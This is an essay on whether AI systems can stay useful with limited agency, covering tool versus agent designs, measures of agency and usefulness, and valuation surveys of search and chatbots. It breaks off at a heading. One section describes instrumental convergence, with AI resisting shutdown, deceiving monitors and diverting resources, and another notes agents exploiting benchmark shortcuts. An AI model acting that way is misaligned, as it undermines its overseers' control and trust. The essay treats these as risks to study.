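# Can AI systems be useful while limiting their agency?

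## What agency is and why some researchers want less of it

Agency is the degree to which an AI system chooses its own steps toward a goal and acts on the world without a human in between. A pocket calculator has almost none. A program has a lot if, when told to find a shop more customers, it writes advertisements, buys space for them and adjusts the budget every night based on sales. Companies now build and sell a lot of software like this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI agents as quickly becoming more powerful, more common and more important to the economy, and notes a growing number of incidents involving them. Some researchers would prefer AI with much less agency. Whether that preference is sensible depends largely on how much usefulness would be lost along with the agency.

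A travel guidebook gives every reader the same information, and the traveller chooses what to do. A chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language, can take the traveller's dates, budget and dislike of steep hills and plan each day, but the traveller still has to open the airline's site, check the price and pay. An assistant with access to the traveller's email and bank card can do those things too. Such assistants are already consumer products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its personal agents, called Dots, can make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). In December 2026, it opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

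The assistant saves the traveller the most work, but it also leaves them the fewest decisions to check before they take effect. A chatbot that recommends a hotel that closed years ago wastes ten minutes of the traveller's time, while an assistant that makes the same mistake could lose the traveller's money by paying a deposit to whoever now owns the hotel's web address.

### Tools, oracles, agents and scaffolds

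The low-agency alternative is usually called tool AI, a system that computes and displays results and leaves every action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known account of the difference between tools and agents in a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong. Both can start by calculating, from the data, which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then shows a person that action, its likely effects and the runners-up, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky expected even very advanced AI to be extremely useful as a tool, and far safer than as an agent.

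*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition limits the system's outputs but not its internal workings. An oracle might be far more intelligent than any person and might have its own goals, so the paper is mostly about ways to control one. Karnofsky's tool, by contrast, has no goals to control. People often use "oracle" and "tool" interchangeably, which makes no difference for a route planner but could make a large one for a very intelligent machine.

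An agent is a system with enough agency that a person can give it a goal and leave it to find and take the steps. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues see no clear line between agents and other AI systems in their OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions.

Most current agents contain a large language model, which by itself only takes in text and returns text. The rest is the scaffold, ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it memory and tools, and acts on its outputs. To plan a trip, for example, the scaffold sends the model the traveller's request and a list of available tools, such as a flight search. The model returns text that names a tool and the details to enter. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output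 indicates that the job is finished.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, show how little code separates the levels. In their simplest case the program prints the model's output and stops. In a multi-step agent, a two-line loop keeps executing the next step for as long as the model's output tells it to continue. The same model could sit inside both programs, so it is a mistake to read a system's agency off the model alone. (If people write the order of the calls in advance, so that the model fills in each step but never picks the next one, the result is a fixed workflow and not an agent.)

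### Agency, capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it to a task. It often rises together with agency, but a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly capable, yet Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people don't usually call it an agent, because it only makes predictions. They do count a "smart" robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, because it learns a map of the room by moving around, checks the dust from time to time and turns itself on or off accordingly. They rate its agency as low, but it has more than AlphaFold does, despite being far less capable. Still, Shavit and colleagues note that better performance can "unlock" agency, since nobody can usefully delegate a twenty-step task to a model that fails at the third step.

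Autonomy is how long and how freely a deployer lets a system run without human involvement. Many factory robots run for long periods with no operator. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) call such robots autonomous but say they lack agency, because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product. A system can also have agency but little autonomy. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot already finds the opportunity and works out how to pursue it, so removing the approval requirement would raise its autonomy without any change to the model.

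### Four features of agency

Chan and colleagues identified four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. They wanted to avoid a definition that sorts systems into agents and non-agents. The later sections rate each case low, medium or high on these four characteristics.

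*Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Chan and colleagues illustrate it with a literature review. With a search engine, underspecification is low because a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the notes. A system with high underspecification needs only the topic and does the searching and compiling itself. A user who stops picking out the relevant papers may lose the ability to do so.

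*Directness of impact* is how far a system's outputs change the world without a human deciding in between. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) contrasts a chatbot that writes malicious code, which does harm if a person then deploys it, with an agent that hacks a website by itself. Similarly, software that recommends data centre cooling settings to an engineer is low on directness, while software that adjusts the cooling itself, as some of Google's has done, is high.

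*Goal-directedness* is how far a system's behaviour is explained by its aiming at some outcome. A program that recognises handwritten digits has little of it, because the picture explains the answer and the answer's consequences play no part. A video site's recommendation system is more goal-directed if engineers have trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to keep people watching over months. Chan and colleagues warn that such a system has an incentive to change what users like and believe if that increases the reward. The definition is about behaviour, so a system counts as goal-directed if it acts *as if* it had an objective, whether or not it has desires. Researchers have tried to turn this idea into formal measures.

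*Long-term planning* is the degree to which a system makes decisions that depend on one another over many steps. A spam filter sorts each message independently, so it does no long-term planning. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft with no human demonstrations. Collecting them takes a long chain of steps, because a player must gather materials for simple tools before making the better ones that can mine diamonds. Chan and colleagues also count predictions over a long time horizon as long-term planning. That seems too broad, since a climate model would score high without making any decisions. The ratings in later sections therefore count only decisions.

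A system can be high on one feature and low on another. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, pursued only victory and planned well ahead, but it could affect only a board game. Developers can also lower the features one at a time. An approval step reduces directness of impact without changing the planning, while a fixed workflow mainly reduces underspecification.

### Why agency brings risk

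One danger of agency is that mistakes can have larger consequences when a system acts on them. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. A chatbot with the same misunderstanding would only have suggested the trip. An assistant can cause this kind of harm without malice or even much intelligence.

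Mitchell and colleagues examine the possible benefits and harms of agents in areas such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and conclude that risks to people increase as users cede control. They oppose building systems that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, and think that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Their evidence is a review of products and earlier research, so it indicates that risk rises as users cede control, but not by how much. They also find that agents become more helpful as their agency increases, which makes it hard to reduce the risks without losing some of the benefits.

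A more general argument applies to almost any goal a system might pursue. Suppose the system plans well enough to take obstacles into account. If someone switches it off halfway, it probably won't achieve its goal, so plans that keep it running score better. Plans that gather money, computing power and access to accounts also score better, because these help with almost anything. And if the operators correct the goal, the system will work towards something else from then on, which counts as a loss by the standard of the original goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones. Chai and Railton list the forms it might take, including planning to prevent humans from turning the system off, deceiving the people who monitor it, and quietly diverting resources.

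The argument that AI systems will seek power applies more strongly to some systems than to others. An assistant whose only goal is one confirmed hotel room by Friday gains almost nothing from more computing power. A system that plans only two steps ahead won't find a plan that starts with disabling its off switch and brings a benefit next year. Even when power would help a system reach its goal, the system may not seek it. The argument is strongest for systems that are highly goal-directed, plan far ahead and have open-ended goals. This makes reducing agency an attractive remedy, because a system that isn't aiming at any outcome in the world gains nothing from staying switched on. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals, takes this idea furthest.

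But agency is much of what people want from these systems. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless to the general public if passengers had to specify every action needed to reach their destination. The taxi must also sometimes avoid an accident in a fraction of a second, too quickly to consult anyone. Underspecification, in the sense used above, is therefore both a risk factor and a benefit, because it lets a person give the system a goal and some constraints without spelling out the means. Chan and colleagues, whose paper warns about agency, also note that a system that needs less human intervention may do the work more cheaply, and that one free to choose its methods may find better ones than a person would have thought of.

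### Three claims about low-agency AI

People who say that AI can be useful without much agency may mean any of three things:

- Some useful low-agency systems exist.
- Most of the benefit of AI can come from low-agency systems.
- Low-agency systems can compete with agents at the most advanced tasks.

Some useful systems, such as search engines and AlphaFold, have little agency, and nobody in this debate denies that. The dispute is over the other two claims, and these examples don't settle either.

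Whether AI can provide most of its benefit at low agency depends on what people use it for, and on how much of the value comes from having work done rather than getting an answer. Shavit and colleagues suggest that having the work done may account for a large share. In their example, a tool that classifies medical scans makes a radiologist slightly more efficient, while one that also compiled the reports and asked patients basic follow-up questions could free enough time to serve many more patients. The example is hypothetical, though, and radiology may not be typical, since some uses, such as finding out what a word means, require only an answer.

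Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a strong case against low-agency systems for the most advanced tasks. It argues first that human oversight limits speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes over each decision, better software can at most double the system's speed, and a competitor who removes the overseer will win. The essay also argues that agency can make a system more intelligent. An agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. It may do considerably better, because it can also choose which data to learn from, what to look up and how long to compute.

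The argument about speed is convincing for trading but much less so for something like drug approval, where the software isn't what takes the time. The argument about intelligence supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because "at least as well" allows for a tie, as Branwen concedes. We need evidence about particular tasks to know the size of any gap.

Low-agency systems might provide most of the benefit that ordinary users get from AI but perform worse than agents on long research projects or in fast-moving markets. In that case, a hospital or a school could do well with low-agency systems, while a company or an army in close competition would be under pressure to use agents.

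## How agency and usefulness are measured and charted

To find out how much usefulness people give up by choosing a low-agency system, researchers have to measure agency and usefulness separately. They have proposed many measures of each, but several of the agency measures also count success. A chart made from those measures will show agency and usefulness rising together, whatever the true relationship between them.

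### Scales with levels

The simplest measures are ladders. Engineers already have one for cars, with six levels that run from a human doing all the driving to a car that never needs a driver. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

- An *operator* plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over at any time.
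- A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- An *approver* steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
- An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the ladder with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. Its user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search queries and summarises the reports the user opens. When the user is an observer, the agent finds the literature, downloads and analyses data, and delivers a finished report. Since the model never changes, they treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, and they also distinguish autonomy from agency.

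However, the autonomy level assigned by their proposed test still depends on capability. The tester first runs the agent without help. If it fails to reach a pass mark, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, and the agent's level is the one at which it first passes. If two developers make the same design decisions but one uses a better model, that developer's agent will pass with less help and so get a higher autonomy level.

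Other measures avoid this problem but have their own. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues score the scaffold's code without running the agent. This is cheap and safe, but Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, timed how long the company's coding agent worked before stopping. They call run time an imperfect proxy, partly because a more capable model can finish the same job sooner.

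Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales: autonomy (adapted from the levels of driving automation), efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, which is close to directness of impact, combines how much a system can change its environment with the kind of environment it acts in. A system that only observes scores 0 in every environment. One with a limited set of actions scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it handles physical objects itself. The top score, 5, goes to a system with near-complete control of a physical environment. The efficacy scale has no obvious place for software that moves money without handling a physical object or waiting for a person. This is an awkward gap because many current agents are software of this kind.

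The goal complexity scale runs from having no goal, through pursuing a single goal directly, to balancing many subgoals and finally generating new goals. Its levels describe what a system is able to pursue, so a better planner scores higher even if its deployer only gives it simple tasks. This scale therefore also mixes agency with capability.

Researchers haven't agreed on which scales to use, or even on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) surveyed the ways of evaluating agents and found no standard definition. It organises the field around five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (staying consistent across memory, context and intent). The four features of Chan and colleagues don't include learning. Companies' definitions differ too. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's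 definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires that the language model direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed workflow that pays a firm's invoices every night would arguably be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's, because people wrote the order of its steps.

Definitions of agency are so loose that a single score hides too much. Separate ratings for underspecification, directness, goal-directedness and planning at least show which part of a system's agency is high.

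### A formula for goal-directedness

Researchers have come closer to defining goal-directedness mathematically than any other feature of agency. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

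To calculate it, a researcher first picks the decisions to study and a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. The next step is to work out how something pursuing that utility would behave at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. At each level the researcher uses the most random behaviour that still achieves the required average score, so as not to assume anything beyond the goal. (Randomness here is entropy, hence the name.) The researcher then picks whichever of these models best predicts what the system really does, and compares it with a uniform guess:

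$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\hat\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $\hat\pi$ is one of the goal-based models, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and heads for it 80% of the time. The best goal-based model predicts the cheese side with probability 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting each side with probability 0.5 gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between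 two options, and one that wandered at random would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because consistent avoidance is equally good evidence of a goal.

The maximum grows with the number of decisions. Over ten such choices it is 6.9, so raw scores for a short task and a long one aren't comparable. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. A program that always prints the same sentence is maximally goal-directed towards printing that sentence, but this result isn't useful, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it outputs. Their experiments used a simulated agent on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge, a much simpler setting than that of an assistant with a browser and an email account. Scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random.

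A mouse that badly wants the cheese can also get a low score. If it has poor eyesight, it may still go the wrong way half the time.

### Looking inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish failures that occur because a model isn't pursuing a goal from those that occur because it misreads its surroundings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from completely open to maze-like. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, they generated ten grids, ran the model ten times on each, and compared its moves with the shortest route.

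The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Accuracy fell further with wall density, from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on habits such as moving right.

In some further tests, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. The goal in its instructions therefore explained most, but not all, of its behaviour.

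For the part of the study on representations, the researchers trained a small neural network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructions got about 70% of squares right. They usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but showed the walls only vaguely. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the errors therefore look like sensible attempts to reach the goal using an imprecise map.

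This is suggestive, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure. A grid allows only four moves, so some mistakes will match the reconstructed map by chance. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did. Editing the model's activity in a single layer also didn't change its moves, so the researchers haven't shown that the model uses the decoded map to choose them.

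### Does the goal depend on who is describing it?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its example is a mouse in a grid with one piece of cheese and no other food. The mouse might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same moves, so the observer chooses which one to attribute to the mouse. The paper then adds a second mouse that competes for the cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

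Some of their examples are weaker objections. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so purposeful and random movement look the same. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure is zero when a system can't affect the outcome. They interpret the measure as the strength of the evidence for a goal, so zero seems right when the behaviour contains no evidence.

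The problem of description is harder, and no formula will remove it. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless accept that these measures can be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. If two systems do the same task, and the researcher fixes the description of the goal beforehand, the researcher can meaningfully compare which behaves more as if it were pursuing that goal. An agency score of 0.1 for a search engine, without such a comparison, means much less.

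### Measures of usefulness

Usefulness seems easier to measure, because people can report whether something helped them. There are four common measures, and each can mislead.

*Task success* is the share of test tasks that a system completes. Developers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to the occupations in a US government database. The tasks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that about 88% of management work is done on computers, but management accounted for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work for 0.3%. A high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a system would help a property manager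 or a solicitor. Lassiter and Bent add that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores, and that evaluations seldom detect this.

*Time saved* is closer to what users care about, but it is easy to count only the part of the work that got faster. Suppose a system drafts a report in ten minutes that would have taken its user two hours, and the user then spends 90 minutes checking the figures. Drafting is 110 minutes faster, but the whole task is only 20 minutes faster. Wang and colleagues note that automation can reduce the effort of doing a task while increasing the need for oversight. It also matters whose time the researcher counts. An agent that takes three hours overnight to do a job that would take its user one hour still saves the user an hour.

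*The payment people demand to give up a service* is a useful measure of the value of free products, since their price doesn't show it. Researchers ask people how much money they would need to go without, say, online maps for a month. The answers are more believable if some participants actually get the money and lose the service. Even then, the amount depends on income and on the alternatives. Someone with two equally good search engines would give up either one for almost nothing, but might want a lot of money to give up both. For a messaging app, the amount also depends on whether the person's friends use it.

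*Adoption* means how many people use a system, and how much. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, average 20 hours a week in the tool. They presumably find it useful, but hours can also be high because jobs run for a long time or because an employer requires people to use the tool. Counting actions is a worse measure of usefulness. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file) that Anthropic sampled from customers' software, but the company notes that its method over-represents jobs with many calls. An agent that edits a file forty times adds forty calls to the count, while a chatbot that solves the problem in one answer without tools adds none.

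### How benchmarks create a link

The same difficulty runs through much of the evidence on agents. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, complain that agent benchmarks conflate intelligence with agency, because they typically measure things like reasoning, choice of tools and the share of tasks completed. To finish a long task alone, a system must be allowed to act alone, be inclined to keep going and be good at the work. The final score doesn't separate these. (Boddy and Joseph would measure agency inside the model instead, but they have only proposed this and haven't run experiments.)

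Wang and colleagues, for example, sort tasks by number of steps and define an agent's autonomy as the highest level of complexity at which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold. This is a sensible guide for deciding what to delegate, but it measures capability, so a chart of autonomy against task success would have a measure of success on both axes.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose four systems help with office work. Two are advisers, which tell the user what to do, and two are agents, which do the work themselves. Each pair has one system with a weak model and one with a strong model. The agency ratings, from 0 to 10, are based on the systems' designs. The benchmark consists of long computer tasks that a system must complete without human help, and the hours come from a trial with real users.

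| Invented system | Agency by design | Long tasks completed alone | Hours saved per user per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak adviser | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Strong adviser | 2 | 0% | 6 |
| Weak agent | 8 | 20% | 2 |
| Strong agent | 8 | 70% | 6 |

In this imaginary office, agency makes no difference to usefulness. Advisers and agents both save four hours on average, and the time saved depends only on the quality of the model. If a researcher measured usefulness with the benchmark instead, agency would appear essential, because the advisers average 0% and the agents 45%. But the advisers scored zero only because the benchmark's rules barred the person who would have carried out their advice.

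Using the benchmark to measure *agency* is also misleading. Hours saved have exactly zero correlation with agency by design, but a correlation of about 0.44 with long tasks completed (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). The strong agent's better model both moves it to the right on the chart and saves its users more time.

None of this shows that usefulness doesn't increase with agency. Someone who wants their inbox dealt with while they sleep needs a system that acts, so for that person a score of zero is accurate for systems that only advise. For most office work, though, a fairer test would have a person work with each system and score what they achieve together, taking into account the time the person spends.

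### Three existing charts

Anthropic has published the chart based on the most data. Its researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the interface other companies use to build on Claude. They had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, grouped similar calls together and plotted each group's average scores. Automated checks of a computer system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both.

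This is good evidence that autonomy and risk don't always rise together in practice. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if people granted more autonomy in risky areas, since the high-autonomy, high-risk corner may be nearly empty because customers are careful there. The scores are Claude's own judgements of individual calls, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. More importantly for this question, the chart doesn't measure usefulness, so a group of calls could appear in the safe corner even if the money spent on them was wasted.

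*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, May 2026) charts autonomy and agency on separate axes, each with five levels, for designers in regulated settings such as public administration. The autonomy levels come from Feng and colleagues. The agency levels range from a model that only reasons about text it receives to one that makes changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. An "autonomous monitor", which scans new legislation all day and posts briefings but can't alter any records, has high autonomy and fairly low agency.

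Their "supertool" has the opposite profile. It can update official records or send formal notices, but a person triggers every step. Safin and Balta rate its agency as high because they define agency by what a system can perceive and affect. It would probably rate low on the four features of Chan and colleagues, since it chooses none of its steps and a human decides on each action. This difference in definition could move the same system from one side of a chart to the other. Safin and Balta also draw curves of equal "viability", meaning how suitable a design is given the legal constraints. They present these curves as a sketch, without measurements of usefulness.

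*The Strong Tools Hypothesis*, an unsigned web page, comes closest to the chart we want. It asks whether systems can combine high power with low agency, and plots four examples by capability and agency. Search is at 0.2 for capability and 0.1 for agency, GPT-3 at 0.4 and 0.3, Claude at 0.6 and 0.5, and "GPT-4 agents?" at 0.8 and 0.7. These points lie at equal intervals on a straight line, which real data almost never do, and the page gives no measurements to support them.

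The position of search is especially odd, because a table on the same page rates Google Search's power as "Very High". If search had a capability of 0.9 on the chart, the points would no longer form a straight line, and search would be an example of a powerful system with little agency. A companion page, *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority*, also divides capability into power and agency, so one axis of the chart contains the other. In *Worked Examples*, on the same site, an autonomous agent gets a power score of 65 against 35 for GPT-4, partly because it can pursue goals autonomously. The strong tools page says that nobody knows the true shape of the relationship and that current measures are only proxies, so the chart is best read as an illustration of one possibility.

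### What a fair chart needs

A fair chart should cover one task at a time. An adviser may be as good as an agent at explaining a contract but useless for keeping a website running overnight, and averaging its scores on the two tasks would hide that difference. A chart of one task can also measure usefulness in a single unit, such as hours saved or the share of patients correctly diagnosed.

The systems being compared should use the same model where possible, because comparing an old chatbot with a new agent mostly shows that models have improved. The research assistant that Feng and colleagues describe would make a good experiment. A developer could build all five versions around one model, give them to similar users, and measure the quality of the reports and how much time users spent on them. AlphaFold and other specialised systems have no agent version, so the best available comparison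 is with whatever else people use for the same job.

Finally, the chart should show the frontier, which is the line through the most useful system at each level of agency. An average also depends on how many weak systems are on the market. In the invented office, suppose three more weak advisers become available, each saving one hour a week. The average for advisers falls from 4 hours to 2.2, but nobody is worse off, because the strong adviser still saves 6. The strong agent also saves 6, so the frontier is flat and a buyer loses no hours by choosing low agency. If the strong agent saved 9 hours, a buyer who chose low agency would give up three hours a week, and could weigh that loss against the risks of higher agency.

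A frontier shows only the best scores, and the top score in a large group is partly luck. If researchers test fifty agents and five advisers, the best agent will tend to look better than it is. Retesting the top systems on new tasks would correct for this. A frontier also includes only systems that somebody has built. If companies put most of their money into agents, low-agency systems may lag because few people have tried to improve them, and the chart would look the same if low agency really did limit usefulness.

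## Encyclopedias, search engines and chatbots that only answer

Online reference works have about as little agency as software can have, and people use them constantly. When a reader opens Wikipedia's article on tides, for example, a server finds the stored page and sends it. Other readers who open the article at that moment get the same text. The server does nothing until a reader requests a page, can't act on the subject of the article, and stops once it has sent the page.

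A search engine does much more work for each request than an encyclopedia does. It has already copied a huge number of web pages and indexed the words on them. When someone types "jaguar top speed", it has to pick out the few suitable pages from all those that mention jaguars. That takes far more capability than fetching a stored article, but hardly any more agency. The search engine still waits for a query and returns a list of links, which the person may or may not open.

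A chatbot writes a new answer instead of finding an existing one. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes its language model as a function that takes a string of words and gives a probability for every possible next word. The program picks a word, adds it to the string and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, then train it further to produce replies that score well, for example when graded by another model.

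This second stage gives the chatbot a target, which an encyclopedia doesn't have. But the target is a good reply, and when people use the chatbot only for questions, its task ends once it has replied. Many chatbots also search the web before answering and choose some of the queries themselves, but they only read what they find.

### What people would need to be paid

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers used large online choice experiments to estimate the value of free services like these. In 2019, Zach Church reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management their finding that the median user would need to be paid $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 to give up email and $3,648 to give up digital maps, which include route planners. Slides by Brynjolfsson (2025) show lower values for video, online shopping, social media, messaging and music. The median for Wikipedia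 was about $150 a year. According to an article in BusinessDay, Wikipedia is worth roughly $42 billion a year to US consumers, none of which appears in GDP.

The search figure works out at $48 a day. Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a blog post about an earlier version of the study, called it hard to believe. There is good reason to doubt it, because the estimate comes from surveys and nobody had to spend a year without Google. People also had to imagine losing every search engine while their colleagues kept theirs. An office worker who couldn't do their job without search might sensibly ask for most of a year's salary.

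Wikipedia's value is less than a hundredth of that, and substitutes probably explain much of the gap. Someone who loses Wikipedia can look for the same facts elsewhere, but losing all search engines also removes the usual way of finding everything else. The services' ranking is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the same approach to chatbots. In March 2026, they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. By fitting a curve to the share of people who accepted each amount, the researchers estimated that half would accept about $11, the median value. The mean was $124.50 because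 a minority valued the tools very highly, and 12% turned down even $500.

Eleven dollars a month is a little over $130 a year, close to the figure for Wikipedia. The comparison is rough, since the surveys were years apart and people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give up chatbots for a whole year. Still, it is surprising that the typical user would give up every chatbot for about as much as it would take to give up Wikipedia. The amount also depends on substitutes, because people who gave up chatbots would still have search engines. If the researchers repeated the search engine question today, people might well ask for less than in 2019, because chatbots can now answer many of the same queries.

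The $11 covers everything people do with these tools, including writing and coding, so it doesn't measure the value of answers alone. But answers may matter a lot. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues held users' other characteristics constant, those who sought information or practical guidance valued the tools significantly more, as did those who used them for technical help. Using them for writing made no significant difference. This is weak evidence, because it is a correlation in one survey and 83% of the sample sought information.

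*What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's web page updating the study, estimates that the total annual benefit to US consumers, beyond what they paid, continued to grow, reaching $183 billion by July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the growth since then came from new users.

### Asking and doing

The best evidence on how much chatbot use consists of questions comes from Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025 and had a language model sort the messages by what the user wanted. *Asking* means seeking information or advice, such as what to look for in a health plan. *Doing* means getting ChatGPT to produce something, such as a more formal version of an email. *Expressing* covers the rest, such as greetings.

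Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. Asking and doing were equally common in July 2024, but by late June 2025 asking had risen to 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%. Among messages about work, about 56% were doing and about 35% were asking.

In most "doing" messages, ChatGPT produces something for the user to act on, such as an email to send or code to run. These messages therefore involve about as little directness of impact as "asking" messages do, and the 40% shouldn't be read as demand for agents.

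Some of the shift from doing to asking may have happened because people began using other tools for some tasks. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to around 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had switched to other tools, including coding agents. But writing also fell, from 36% to 24%, so programmers switching tools can't explain the whole shift.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a move in the opposite direction. Its main figure is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, which is a difference between two settings, not a change over time. A similar pattern was already visible in 2025, and "asking" is still the largest category outside work. The data also come only from personal accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that they exclude companies' accounts and Codex, OpenAI's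 coding agent, and so probably under-represent business and technical use.

Users seem happier with answers than with drafts and pictures. Chatterji and colleagues had a model check each user's next message for signs of satisfaction or annoyance. By July 2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones, and messages seeking answers were substantially more likely to get a good rating than messages asking the chatbot to produce something. Direct feedback from users showed the same pattern.

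However, users may be satisfied with a wrong answer when they can't easily tell it is wrong, such as when they ask whether two medicines are safe together. They can see at once that a picture has an extra finger or that a program doesn't run, and making or analysing images and other media had the lowest ratio of good to bad interactions of any topic, at 1.7 to 1.

### What the person still does

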